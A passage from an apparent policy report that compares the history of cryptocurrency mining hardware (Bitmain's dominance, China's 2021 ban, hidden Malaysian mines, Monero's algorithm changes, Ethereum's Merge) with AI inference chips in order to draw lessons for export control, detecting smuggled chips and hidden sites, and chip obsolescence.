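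| Period | What the share measures | Bitmain | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sales revenue, all cryptocurrency mining hardware | 74.5% | not given |
| First half of 2019 | Computing power sold | 65.2% | Canaan, 21.9% |
| June 2024 | Hashrate of surveyed miners | 82.0% | MicroBT, 15.0% |

The 2017 figure comes from Bitmain's listing document, as reported in Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. Canaan paid for the study behind the 2019 figures. That study gives all makers outside the top three a combined share of only 5% and does not list MicroBT. BitMEX Research put MicroBT's 2019 share at 35%, according to Cryptonewz's *Competition Between Bitcoin Mining ASIC Manufacturers Is Heating Up*. Both estimates could be right only if MicroBT sold most of its machines in the second half of the year.

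The most recent reliable figures are from 2024, when Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan together had 99% of the market, including Canaan's 2.1%. The Cambridge centre surveyed firms with 48% of the network's hashrate and collected no hashrate data from China. Since all three manufacturers are Chinese, including miners in China would be unlikely to make the supply look much less concentrated.

The chip foundry TSMC reserved its limited capacity for customers who paid in advance, and Bitmain could pay more than its rivals, according to Canaan's prospectus. With more wafers, Bitmain could sell more machines while they were still worth buying. Manufacturers of mining machines set prices so that a machine would pay for itself in 150 to 300 days, and their sales in 2017 and 2018 came to about 60% of everything miners earned.

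Falling coin prices then drove out makers with less cash. Canaan's average price per TH/s of mining power fell from 1,014 yuan in early 2018 to 60 yuan a year later, when each TH/s cost 206 yuan to make. A company needed reserves to sell at less than a third of cost and still order the next generation of chips. Bitmain suffered too, but its 2017 revenue was $2.5 billion, against Canaan's 1.3 billion yuan (about $200 million).

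Makers could also mine with machines they did not sell. ASICMiner began that way, and in 2018 Bitmain had 11 mining farms in China. Taylor points out that a maker that mines for itself can start as soon as the chips arrive, with no packaging, shipping or customer support. *Arms Race Flips* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) attributes makers' mining in 2025 to weak demand. Makers could not easily cancel wafer orders without harming their relations with the foundries, so they mined with their surplus machines. Bitdeer, a maker run by a Bitmain co-founder, raised its own hashrate from 8.9 million TH/s in December 2024 to 22.5 million in July 2025.

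New makers of bitcoin mining chips have had an easier time since 2022, partly because advances in chip processes have slowed, according to TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin’s Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025). Block, Auradine and Bitdeer have entered the market. By March 2026 Bitdeer had about 7% of the world's hashrate, according to Fortune's *Bitdeer*, but that figure counts the mining it controls, not the machines it has sold.

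### What carries over to AI chips

AI companies have the same reason to specialise that miners had. When a single computation runs on enough hardware, the total savings from a specialised chip cover the cost of designing it. Taylor made this argument in 2017 and gave Google's neural-network chips as an example. In 2018 his research group credited specialised data centres with order-of-magnitude gains in cost and energy efficiency (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*).

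Specialised AI chips have mostly offered smaller efficiency gains than bitcoin mining chips did. The Avalon rig did about 33 times as much work per joule as a good GPU. In OpenAI's own tests, Jalapeño does less than twice as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Nvidia's GPUs already contain circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that AI needs, whereas the GPUs of 2012 had none built for SHA-256. Taalas claims a tenfold saving in power, but only for one fixed model.

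Design also costs far more. Taalas spent $30 million on its first chip, nearly 190 times what ASICMiner raised, although it avoided HBM and never had to support a second model. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a programmable inference chip that saves 30% of what it would otherwise spend on GPUs. It recovers the cost once it has replaced

$500 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $1.7 billion

worth of GPUs. Few companies buy that many for inference, so most would have to buy a specialised chip from someone else or do without.

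Mining chips need almost no memory, so their makers competed only for wafers. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a shortage of it can delay production even when the foundry is ready.

Mining software is a short loop, so a buyer could plug in a machine and start earning the same day. Jalapeño, by contrast, needs new low-level code for each new family of models. A company that adopts an inference chip therefore has to trust the supplier to keep supporting new models, and Etched's retreat from its transformer-only design shows how hard that was to promise.

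Bitcoin mining chips and inference chips differ most in who buys them. Butterfly Labs sold its Jalapeno mining machine for $149, and the buyer needed no customers because the Bitcoin network paid the reward. The owner of an inference chip has to find people who will pay for its output. If the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute use half of it for inference, and they moved all that work to specialised chips, their five decisions would convert about 35% of the world's AI compute. The change could therefore come in large steps, and a government could learn about each one by asking a single company.

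### Google's TPU and the inference startups

Google put its first TPU, which could only run trained models, into its data centres in 2015. It reported in 2017 that the chip ran its neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of the same period. That lead was almost as large as the one mining ASICs had in 2013, yet Google still buys GPUs in huge numbers 11 years after deploying its first TPU. For years, other companies could only rent TPUs in Google's data centres, and Nvidia added matrix circuits to its own chips. Neither Nvidia nor AMD added mining circuits to its chips in response to mining ASICs.

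| Chip | First use or delivery | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | January 2013 | Over 99% of hashrate within 11 months |
| Google TPU | 2015 | In wide use at Google in 2026, alongside GPUs |
| Etched | July 2026 | First rack with one trading firm |
| Taalas HC1 | February 2026 | AMD bought the company in November 2026 |

Groq, a startup founded in 2016, had its own inference chip for years before Nvidia licensed its technology. Cerebras and SambaNova also sell fast inference hardware, and neither has displaced the GPU. Specialised chips may now spread fastest if Nvidia and AMD sell them, because both companies can offer them alongside GPUs to customers who already use their software. This is easier for export officials to handle than 37 startups, because Nvidia and AMD already apply for licences and BIS already has contacts at both companies.

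Officials would have more trouble measuring the spread of specialised inference chips. Bitcoin's difficulty gives the total mining capacity every two weeks, including machines that makers never sold, but AI has no comparable public figure. Analysts could follow bitcoin's change from GPUs to ASICs almost as it happened, but they might learn of a similar change at a large AI company only when the company chose to announce it.

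## China's 2021 mining ban, resale and detection

Bitcoin's difficulty shows how much mining capacity is running worldwide, but not where the machines are. Their location mattered in 2021, when China, home to nearly half of all Bitcoin mining, ordered its miners to stop. The world's hashrate fell sharply in June but had nearly recovered by December, partly because miners had moved machines out of China. Mining also continued within China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), a quarterly estimate from the mining company Luxor, puts the country's share at 12.2%, third after the United States and Russia.

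### The orders of 2021

Inner Mongolia, a coal-burning region that had missed its energy targets, acted first, announcing in March 2021 that it would close all cryptocurrency mines by the end of April. On May 21 the Financial Stability and Development Committee, a body under China's cabinet, promised a national crackdown on mining and trading. Xinjiang and Qinghai issued their own orders on June 9, and on June 18 Sichuan gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected mines.

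China also told banks in June to stop handling cryptocurrency transactions, according to The Ghana Report's *US leads Bitcoin mining as China ban takes effect*. On September 24 the central bank and nine other agencies declared all business related to virtual currencies illegal. The national planning agency banned new mines and told provinces to phase out existing ones.

Sichuan enforced its order through the electricity supply. Because the provincial government could instruct the power company, it did not need to identify the chips or their owners, or to get help from Bitmain. But it could reach only the mines that the power company knew about.

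When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners already knew how to pack up a mine and rebuild it elsewhere. Each year they moved their machines south for Sichuan's cheap hydropower in the rainy season and returned to Xinjiang's coal power in the dry season. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

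### The fall to zero and the return

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published the best-known figures on where miners were:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban. It then dropped to zero in July and August 2021 and jumped to 22.3% in September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

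Global hashrate is better evidence of a real shutdown, because miners can fake their location but not the blocks they find. It fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s) on June 27, 2021. Just under six months later, on December 21, it had recovered to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban. It set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

The low in June was one day's estimate, which depends on how many blocks miners happened to find that day. The Cambridge centre's own measure of the initial drop was 38%, as The Ghana Report notes. If China still had 46% of the world's mining just before the ban, a 38% drop means that about five-sixths of its machines stopped:

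38 ÷ 46 ≈ 83%.

China's share of mining was already shrinking, so the fraction of Chinese miners that shut down may have been closer to all. Either way, the orders shut down most of a large industry within weeks.

### Why the map misled

Most miners join a mining pool, a service that combines their guesses and divides the rewards. When a mine connects to the pool's servers, the pool sees its IP address, which usually indicates the country. The Cambridge centre asked three or four pools to add up their hashrate by country and send the centre the totals. The pools were more willing to take part because the centre never saw individual addresses.

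These pools covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate, and the centre assumed that the rest had the same distribution. Pools that had been based in China dominated the sample. In January 2022, when the pools covered 33%, the centre estimated China's share at 21% of the world's hashrate, of which it had observed about 7 percentage points and extrapolated the other 14.

Miners could also hide their location by using a virtual private network or another proxy, which passes on their traffic under its own address. The map showed 3.06% of mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mines in either country.

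Proxies also explain the sudden return better than new mines do. The 30 EH/s that appeared in China in September 2021 would have needed about 320,000 Antminer S19s, a common Bitmain model of the time that makes 95 trillion guesses per second. They would have used about a gigawatt, more power than anyone could have secretly found in a month. The centre thinks many miners kept running through the summer behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer, so the reported zero overstated the ban's success.

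According to the centre, distortions like this are rare outside moments of shock, because a distant proxy slows a miner's connection and costs it income. But the cost is small. Miners find a block every 600 seconds or so, and a miner whose messages take an extra 0.2 seconds wastes roughly

0.2 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.03%

of its work. That would hardly deter someone who risks losing the whole mine. A location check by signal delay, of the kind proposed for AI chips, is harder to fool, because a proxy can lengthen the delay but not shorten it.

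### Mining in China today

The Cambridge map's data end in January 2022, according to the centre's *Change Log*. The main source since then is Hashrate Index, Luxor's data service. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the service combines pool data with figures on machine sales and miners' firmware. Luxor runs a pool, trades machines and sells firmware, so it has its own data on each, though its customers may not be typical.

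| Estimate | China (EH/s) | China's share | World (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 145 | 14.1% | about 1,030 |
| January 2026 | 125 | 11.7% | 1,066 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 120 | 12.0% | 1,004 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 115 | 12.2% | 940 |

A rival firm, CryptoQuant, estimated China's share of Bitcoin mining at 15% to 20% in late 2025, according to *China Returns as Third Largest BTC Mining Hub With a 14% Share*.

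In absolute terms, China now probably has more hashrate than before the ban, when it had roughly 75 to 90 EH/s. Newer machines do more work per watt, so its mines may use less power than in 2021. The amount is still large. Bitcoin mining worldwide used electricity at a rate of 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, according to preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). That is an average of 21.7 gigawatts, and if Chinese mines are as efficient as the rest, their share is

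21.7 × 115 ÷ 1,066 ≈ 2.3 gigawatts.

SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips in China amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts. The country's hidden mines may amount to more, even though the government controls the power grid and has banned mining outright.

Enforcement does have an effect. Xinjiang shut down mines in December 2025, and China's hashrate fell by about 13%, according to Philpot's second-quarter update. Philpot's third-quarter update attributes the further decline to continuing enforcement there, but the table doesn't support this. Between January and the third quarter, China lost 8% of its hashrate while the world lost 12%, so low mining income is enough to explain the decline.

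Brokers and distributors had also been sending large batches of machines to Xinjiang during 2025, according to industry sources quoted in TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) attributes mining's comeback to cheap electricity and a boom in data centre construction in some energy-rich provinces. Local authorities in those provinces had spare power and a reason to sell it, which may explain why some mines lasted so long.

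### Where the machines went

The United States gained most from the ban. Its hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 the following January. Some of the increase came from China, but American companies were also installing new machines they had already ordered, and the figures do not separate the two. The US share of global hashrate had also been rising before the ban, from 10.6% in January 2021 to 21.8% in June.

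Kazakhstan, which borders Xinjiang, had cheap coal power and became the second-largest mining country by August. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. Then the power grid failed repeatedly, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s, and the country was no longer in the world's top ten. Russia also has cheap energy and borders China, but its hashrate fell in late 2021, perhaps because its central bank wanted to outlaw mining.

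The export of so many machines at once also depressed their price. Bitmain paused its spot sales in June 2021 to ease the pressure on the market while its customers looked for power abroad. The fall in bitcoin's price, which had halved since April, also contributed, because a mining machine is worth roughly what its owner expects it to earn. Buyers in Texas with spare power could now get machines for less.

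### What a used machine is worth

A mining machine's value depends mainly on how much electricity it needs per guess. Hashrate Index therefore publishes weekly prices for used and new machines in four tiers of efficiency. Miners measure income as hashprice, the dollars that 1,000 TH/s earns in a day. A machine that uses *e* joules per trillion guesses needs *e* kilowatts to produce 1,000 TH/s, or 24 × *e* kilowatt-hours a day, so it covers its electricity as long as power costs less than

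hashprice ÷ (24 × *e*).

In February 2026 the hashprice reached a record low of about $28. The table shows the break-even electricity price at that level and at twice that level.

| Joules per trillion guesses | Example | Break-even at $28 | Break-even at $56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Good recent machine | 7.8 cents per kWh | 15.6 cents |
| 25 | Older machine | 4.7 cents | 9.3 cents |
| 34 | Antminer S19 | 3.4 cents | 6.9 cents |
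| 100 | Antminer S9 | 1.2 cents | 2.3 cents |

Miners in the Cambridge centre's 2024 survey paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a hashprice of $28, an S19 would lose money for most of them but could earn something for an owner paying two cents. This difference keeps a resale market going. Of the surveyed firms that answered a question about old equipment, 75.8% said they reuse it, sell it, donate it or have it refurbished.

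The firms expected to retire 11.1% of their hashrate in the second half of 2024. The same share of the whole network was 61.8 EH/s, or about 650,000 machines with the hashrate of an S19. The firms expected 13.1% of the retired hashrate to become waste, so up to 565,000 machines could have gone to new uses in six months, although that number includes machines sent for recycling. If owners retire 11.1% every half-year, a machine stays with its first owner for about four and a half years. The centre assumes a maximum economic life of five years in its electricity model.

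It is less certain that old machines end up wherever power is cheapest. Hashrate has grown over the past year in Ethiopia, Paraguay and Laos, which have cheap hydropower, but Philpot attributes much of this growth to modern equipment. Kaan Farahani, an analyst at Luxor, says owners switch off their least efficient machines first. Luxor estimated that machines with 252 EH/s were idle in the second quarter of 2026, equal to a quarter of the working network's hashrate. Their owners could switch many of them on again if the price of bitcoin rose.

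A mining machine earns fewer coins as other miners add hardware, but an old inference chip produces the same number of tokens each day however many chips other people buy. A company selling tokens would still earn less as competition lowered prices. But someone who needs the output, such as a government running a model for its own use, could keep using the chip until it broke. Regulators would therefore underestimate smuggled AI chips if they assumed that the chips lost their importance within five years, as mining machines mostly do.

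### Finding mines by their electricity

Malaysia has the best record of finding hidden mines, because its miners steal power. Mining is legal there if miners pay for their electricity. In November 2025 the energy ministry told parliament that Tenaga Nasional, the national power company, had found 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining since 2020. The thefts had cost it 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion, by August 2025.

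That is about $80,000 for each site. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 800,000 kilowatt-hours, which is what a site drawing 90 kilowatts uses in a year. A typical hidden mine was therefore probably a shop or house with a few dozen machines, or fewer if it ran for several years.

Miners usually bypass the meter, so their bills look like those of an ordinary household. The power company can still detect the theft by also metering the local substation. If the substation delivers 500 kilowatts to a street, the wires lose 20 and the customers' meters add up to 390, someone is using 90 kilowatts without paying. Tenaga Nasional has been installing smart meters at substations to make this comparison continuously, and it keeps a database of owners and tenants suspected of theft.

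Investigators can narrow their search to a building by looking for the heat that miners have to blow outdoors. Mining machines turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Malaysian teams were flying drones with thermal cameras over shops and abandoned houses, while police used handheld sensors to look for unusual power use. In 2021, police in the Malaysian city of Miri crushed 1,069 seized machines with a steamroller, which kept them off the resale market.

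The Malaysian total also shows the limits of the method. Investigators have raided thousands of sites, yet Luxor still estimates that Malaysia has about 6 EH/s of mining, including legal mines. A miner who pays the full bill creates no gap between the readings of the two sets of meters. To find that miner, the power company has to notice that a laundry or warehouse uses far more electricity than similar businesses, and an inspector has to find out why.

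### The American survey

By early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, had identified 137 mining facilities from public information. The 101 for which it had data could together draw a little over 10 gigawatts, an average of about 100 megawatts each. The EIA estimated that mining accounted for between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity consumption. Because this range was so wide, the agency wanted better data and tried asking miners directly.

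In late January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration announced a compulsory survey of commercial miners. Companies had to report each facility's location, power supplier and electricity use, along with the number and age of its machines and their total hashrate, or face fines of more than $10,000 a day. The same information about AI chips would make up most of a national register.

The survey lasted less than a month. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed survey and invite comments before the White House budget office approves it. The EIA had instead obtained emergency approval, saying that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the power grid. Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on February 22. They argued that there was no emergency and that the answers would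 expose confidential business information. A federal judge in Texas issued a temporary restraining order the next day. In a settlement about a week later, the EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to invite comments on any new version.

The EIA lost on procedure, so the case did not decide whether the government may collect such data. An agency that wanted to survey AI data centres could avoid the same challenge by allowing time for comments. This would delay the results, which is a problem if officials want the survey because something has already gone wrong.

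Voluntary surveys are an alternative, but they miss the people a regulator most wants to find. In the Cambridge centre's survey, three-quarters of the reported hashrate was in the United States, and none was in China.

### The shut-down function in Bitmain's machines

In April 2017 anonymous researchers disclosed a flaw they called Antbleed in the firmware of several Bitmain models, including the Antminer S9. At random intervals of up to 11 minutes, each machine contacted a server at an address Bitmain controlled and sent its serial number, network hardware address and IP address. If the server returned "false", the machine stopped mining. The researchers estimated that the function could affect up to 70% of the world's mining equipment.

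Bitmain said it had written the code to let owners shut down stolen machines remotely, had never finished the feature, and had left it in by mistake. Nobody showed that Bitmain had ever used the function. But the machines did not verify the server they contacted, so anyone who took over its address or intercepted the traffic could have switched them off.

Owners could redirect the request back to the machine itself by adding one line to a file on it, and Bitmain soon released firmware without the function. The episode shows that one manufacturer could have built a live register of most of the world's mining machines, and a way to switch them off, without its customers noticing, but that the control was of little use once they had noticed.

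Owners have since gained more control over their machines. In the Cambridge centre's 2024 survey, only 44.4% of the hashrate ran on the manufacturer's firmware, while 26.4% ran on Vnish, which another company makes, and 17.6% ran on firmware that miners had developed themselves. Most miners who switch want higher speed or lower power use rather than distrusting Bitmain, but a government still could not rely on Bitmain to update every machine.

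The firmware of an AI chip is much harder to replace. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a control in signed firmware would survive the simple edit that defeated Bitmain's. Buyers also know that such a control would be hard to remove. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. The discovery of a hidden control would confirm such suspicions, so a government that wanted a shut-down function would probably have to announce it and accept some lost sales.

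### Could inference sites hide as mines did?

Large AI data centres could not be hidden the way Malaysian mines are. A gigawatt site for OpenAI's Jalapeño would use over 10,000 times as much power as the average mine that Tenaga Nasional found. Such sites also have few enough owners for a regulator to ask them directly. Judging by their power use, small inference sites are harder to find.

| Site | Power | Equivalent in Antminer S19s |
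|---|---|---|
| Average US mine on the EIA's list | about 100 MW | 31,000 |
| Hidden mine in Malaysia, estimated | about 90 kW | 28 |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack, chips only | about 86 kW | 27 |
| Five Taalas servers with ten cards each | 12.5 kW | 4 |

A single rack of Nvidia GPUs can run a trillion-parameter model and uses about as much electricity as a hidden Malaysian mine. Five servers with Taalas's planned second chip might hold a model of the same size. If the new cards draw as much power as Taalas's first ones, the five servers would use no more power than four mining machines.

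An inference site would not need an unusual internet connection either. If a rack generates 100,000 tokens per second and processes eight prompt tokens for each one it generates, it exchanges 900,000 tokens per second with its users. At four bytes per token, this is 29 megabits per second, which many home connections can carry. The fast links are all inside the rack, whereas a hidden training site would need many racks and the network equipment to join them.

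Cooling makes a GPU rack harder to hide than a mine of the same size. A mine needs little more than fans and a basic building, and it can tolerate interruptions. AI sites generally need better cooling and networking and much more capital, according to TheEnergyMag. The GB200 rack uses liquid cooling, which would be conspicuous in a shop. Taalas's cards do not need it, and if a chip like that could run a strong model, it would remove one of the few physical differences between a hidden inference site and a hidden mine.

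Electricity also takes a much smaller share of income at a hidden AI site than at a hidden mine. At a hashprice of $32, a recent mining machine that uses 15 joules per trillion guesses earns about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, earns about $1.43. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would take 7% of the GPU's income and more than all of the mining machine's. An AI operator can easily afford to pay for power instead of stealing it, so the meter comparisons that exposed thousands of Malaysian mines would not reveal the site. The operator also doesn't need to move to Xinjiang or Ethiopia for cheap electricity, and can set up wherever a few dozen kilowatts would look normal.

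The easiest place to hide an inference site is inside another data centre. One 86-kilowatt rack in a 20-megawatt building accounts for less than half a percent of the load, and its heat leaves through the shared cooling system. The landlord might know only that a tenant rents a cage. Neither the power company nor a drone could identify the rack, so a regulator would need the chips' serial numbers or records of who rents the space.

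Former mines will also complicate the search. About 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had already switched some of their power to AI or similar computing, and more than 40% of the rest were definitely looking into it. A converted mine may keep its grid connection, though its power use might become steadier, since miners switch off when electricity is expensive and AI operators mostly can't. But a site that generates training data could pause as a mine does, leaving the power company little reason to suspect that the machines had changed.

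## Mining chips after Monero and Ethereum changed their algorithms

Bitcoin miners who shipped their machines out of China in 2021 could use them anywhere, because Bitcoin's algorithm is the same everywhere. By contrast, Monero, a currency that hides who pays whom, changed its mining algorithm four times between April 2018 and November 2019, and Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022. The effect on mining hardware matters for AI because the usable stock of smuggled chips would shrink on its own if the chips went out of date quickly.

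### Monero's hidden ASICs

Monero's first algorithm, CryptoNight, used a moderate amount of memory for each guess, which made ASICs for it expensive to build. In February 2018, dEBRYUNE and dnaleor announced in *PoW change and key reuse* that the project would change the algorithm slightly twice a year, and at once if ASICs appeared. One of their reasons was that a government could order the few companies that make specialised hardware to build in a kill switch or sell only to licensed owners. They thought that licensing ordinary computers would probably be infeasible.

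ASICs were probably mining Monero already. Its hashrate had risen from 60 million guesses per second (60 MH/s) in March 2017 to more than 750 MH/s in February 2018, though its price had also risen from about $12 to $500, which would have attracted GPU owners. Before the first change, on April 6, a writer on HackerNoon proposed checking the hashrate five to ten days after the change. By then, the writer reasoned, owners of GPUs and ordinary processors would have updated their software, but ASIC owners would need months to get new chips, so any hashrate still missing would have come from ASICs.

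Kurokawa (2018), in *Forking for ASIC Resistance*, estimated that Monero lost almost 50% of its hashrate, or about 500 MH/s, when it changed its algorithm. He found about the same amount on a version of Monero that had kept the old algorithm. ASICs are the simplest explanation for both figures, but Kurokawa notes that no one can tie hashrate to a type of machine, so the figures don't prove that ASICs were responsible. The Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias reported a fall to 20% of the old level, but that early figure probably also reflected miners who had not yet updated their software.

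The hidden fleet may have been tiny. Bitmain's Antminer X3, a CryptoNight ASIC, made 220,000 guesses per second and drew 550 watts, so 500 MH/s needed only

500,000,000 ÷ 220,000 ≈ 2,300 machines,

which would have drawn about 1.25 megawatts. Kurokawa calculates that it would take 1.25 million cheap AMD GPUs to match them, and at 150 watts each those would draw 188 megawatts. An electricity company would have had little chance of noticing the ASICs.

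Bitmain announced the X3 in March at a price of $12,000, after Monero's developers had said they would change the algorithm. By the end of May it cost $1,900. Its buyers could still mine smaller currencies that used CryptoNight, but not Monero, which mattered most.

Kurokawa doubted that Monero's algorithm change was worth it. Losing half its hashrate made Monero cheaper to attack. He also thought GPU owners could have outvoted Bitmain if it had abused its position, since AMD alone shipped 19.6 million GPUs in 2017.

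### From twice-yearly changes to RandomX

CryptUnit, a mining website, gives the dates of the four changes:

| Date | New algorithm | Hashrate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| April 6, 2018 | CryptoNight V7 | about 1,000 to 500 MH/s |
| October 19, 2018 | CryptoNight V8 | not given |
| March 10, 2019 | CryptoNight R | 1,300 to 210 MH/s |
| November 30, 2019 | RandomX | not comparable |

Changing Monero's algorithm every six months did not make ASICs permanently unprofitable, contrary to what a writer on HackerNoon had expected. Early in 2019 a pseudonymous analyst, MoneroCrusher, found patterns typical of ASICs in the nonces recorded in Monero's blocks and estimated that ASICs made up more than 85% of the network, according to CryptoSlate. When the algorithm changed in March, the hashrate fell by 83%, according to CryptoGlobe (2019). The 83% figure was an early reading, but it is close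 to MoneroCrusher's estimate.

Chip designers had therefore adapted to the October change in less than five months, plus any extra time they had from seeing the code before it took effect. A machine with such a short life can still be profitable if few miners have one, as with Avalon's first bitcoin rigs.

With RandomX, Monero's developers tried to remove the advantage of ASICs instead of repeatedly cancelling it by changing the algorithm. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that an algorithm meant to resist ASICs has to use what ordinary processors do well. For each guess, a miner runs several randomly generated programs that mix whole-number arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and branches, and uses about 2 gigabytes of shared memory. According to RandomX's documentation, there are 2^512 possible programs, so a designer can't lay out circuits for them in advance.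 A chip that ran them all well would be much like an ordinary processor. Trail of Bits and three other security firms audited the design before Monero adopted it.

RandomX kept specialised machines off the market for nearly four years. In September 2023 Bitmain began selling the Antminer X5, which makes 212,000 guesses per second at 1,350 watts. CriptoNoticias reported that Riccardo Spagni, Monero's former lead developer, said it was a board of processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design, and not an ASIC. A Monero contributor claimed that the X5 was no more efficient than a set of AMD Ryzen processors, and that Bitmain had probably been mining with such machines since about 2021. If so, RandomX kept specialised machines out of Monero mining for only about two years.

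Bitmain put a more powerful machine, the Antminer X9, on sale in December 2025 for $5,600, with shipping due to start in July 2026. It makes a million guesses per second at 2,472 watts, or about 2.5 joules per thousand guesses, against 6.4 for the X5. If the X5 was only as efficient as a Ryzen of its time, the X9 is about 2.6 times as efficient as that Ryzen. By Kurokawa's figures, the X3 had been 40 times as efficient as a GPU, so RandomX has reduced but not removed the advantage of specialised machines.

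Monero's developers released a second version of RandomX in March 2026. Its random programs are 50% longer and each guess takes 53% more operations, according to the developer SChernykh in *RandomX v2 testing*. The extra work slows every machine, so the relevant comparison is how much work each does per joule. According to CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure*, the X5 and X9 will still be able to mine, but with a smaller advantage. An expert quoted there expects Bitmain to respond with new optimisations.

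### Ethereum's machines after September 2022

Ethereum stopped using miners on September 15, 2022, when it switched to proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up coins add the blocks. The switch is known as the Merge. A week earlier, miners were making 874 trillion guesses per second (TH/s) with hardware worth an estimated $8 billion, according to Hashrate Index (2022). Most of the hardware was GPUs, but some companies used ASICs.

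The obvious place to move the ASICs was Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency that split from Ethereum in 2016 and still used mining and the same algorithm. BIT Mining, which owned Ethereum ASICs, said before the Merge that it might move them there, according to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?*. The Defiant noted that the ASICs could mine few other currencies.

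GPU owners chose Ethereum Classic too. Its hashrate was 51.6 TH/s on September 6, when Fortune (2022) described it as miners' main destination. It peaked at about 312 TH/s some 11 hours after the Merge, 4.7 times its level of the day before, according to Forkast's *ETC mining hashrate reaches ATH after ‘Merge’; two proof-of-work chains are rising*. Extra miners do not bring extra coins, so each machine's share fell by

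1 − 1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 79%.

An Ethereum ASIC could therefore still run after the Merge, but with a far smaller income than before.

Ethereum Classic and two new offshoots of Ethereum together absorbed about 30% of Ethereum's peak hashrate. An estimated 20% to 30% of miners shut down, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022). Others tried mining currencies such as Ravencoin, then left as the coins lost value.

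GPU owners could also sell to people who had never mined, such as gamers, because the cards were still as useful for gaming. But prices fell, so miners sold at a loss. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reports that many graphics cards had halved in price since January, partly because miners were selling theirs second-hand and had mostly stopped buying new ones. After the Merge, GPU values in China fell by as much as 40%, according to CryptoSlate's *Miners flee PoW tokens as token prices tank, GPU value flounders*.

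Mining companies moved into AI more often than their chips did. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business largely on data-centre GPUs that it bought for the purpose. Mining cards were mostly gaming cards with little memory. Kimi K2.6, which takes up 500 gigabytes, would need 63 cards of 8 gigabytes each, and the connections between them would be slow. One such card can run a small model like Llama 3.1 8B. Former miners' electricity was more valuable than their cards. "What [ether miners] do have is a lot of power," an industry figure said in Blockworks' *Ex-ETH Miner Hive Blockchain Eyes Buying Opportunities Post-Merge*. Hive first switched its GPUs to mining Ethereum Classic.

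### How obsolescence limits an illicit stock

Suppose smugglers bring 100,000 chips a year into a country. The stock of useful chips levels off at 500,000 if each chip stays useful for five years, but at 100,000 if each stays useful for one. Better enforcement also reduces the stock sooner when chips have shorter useful lives. If customs officers halve the inflow, the stock of one-year chips falls to 50,000 within a year, while the stock of five-year chips takes five years to fall to 250,000.

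A CryptoNight ASIC built for Monero's October 2018 algorithm could mine Monero for less than five months, so its owner had to keep buying new machines to continue mining. If AI chips became obsolete that quickly, a government could deal with past smuggling by stopping new shipments and waiting. Ethereum's GPUs were at the other extreme, because new owners bought them when their first use ended.

### Why most AI chips would last longer

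A currency's users can make a mining chip obsolete by changing the algorithm, because a miner gets paid only if everyone else's software accepts the block. An AI chip's owner doesn't need anyone else's software to accept its output. If every leading developer abandoned the transformer, a chip that runs only transformers would still run the old ones, and no government could disable it by changing a standard.

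Even a currency can make its miners' chips obsolete only if its users accept the new algorithm. In 2026 a minority of Bitcoin's users switched to a different algorithm, BLAKE2b, after a dispute over new rules. In *Draft BIP*, the developer Luke Dashjr complains that nearly all existing miners deliberately broke those rules, and he considers their blocks invalid. But the miners stayed on the old chain, where their SHA-256 machines still earn coins.

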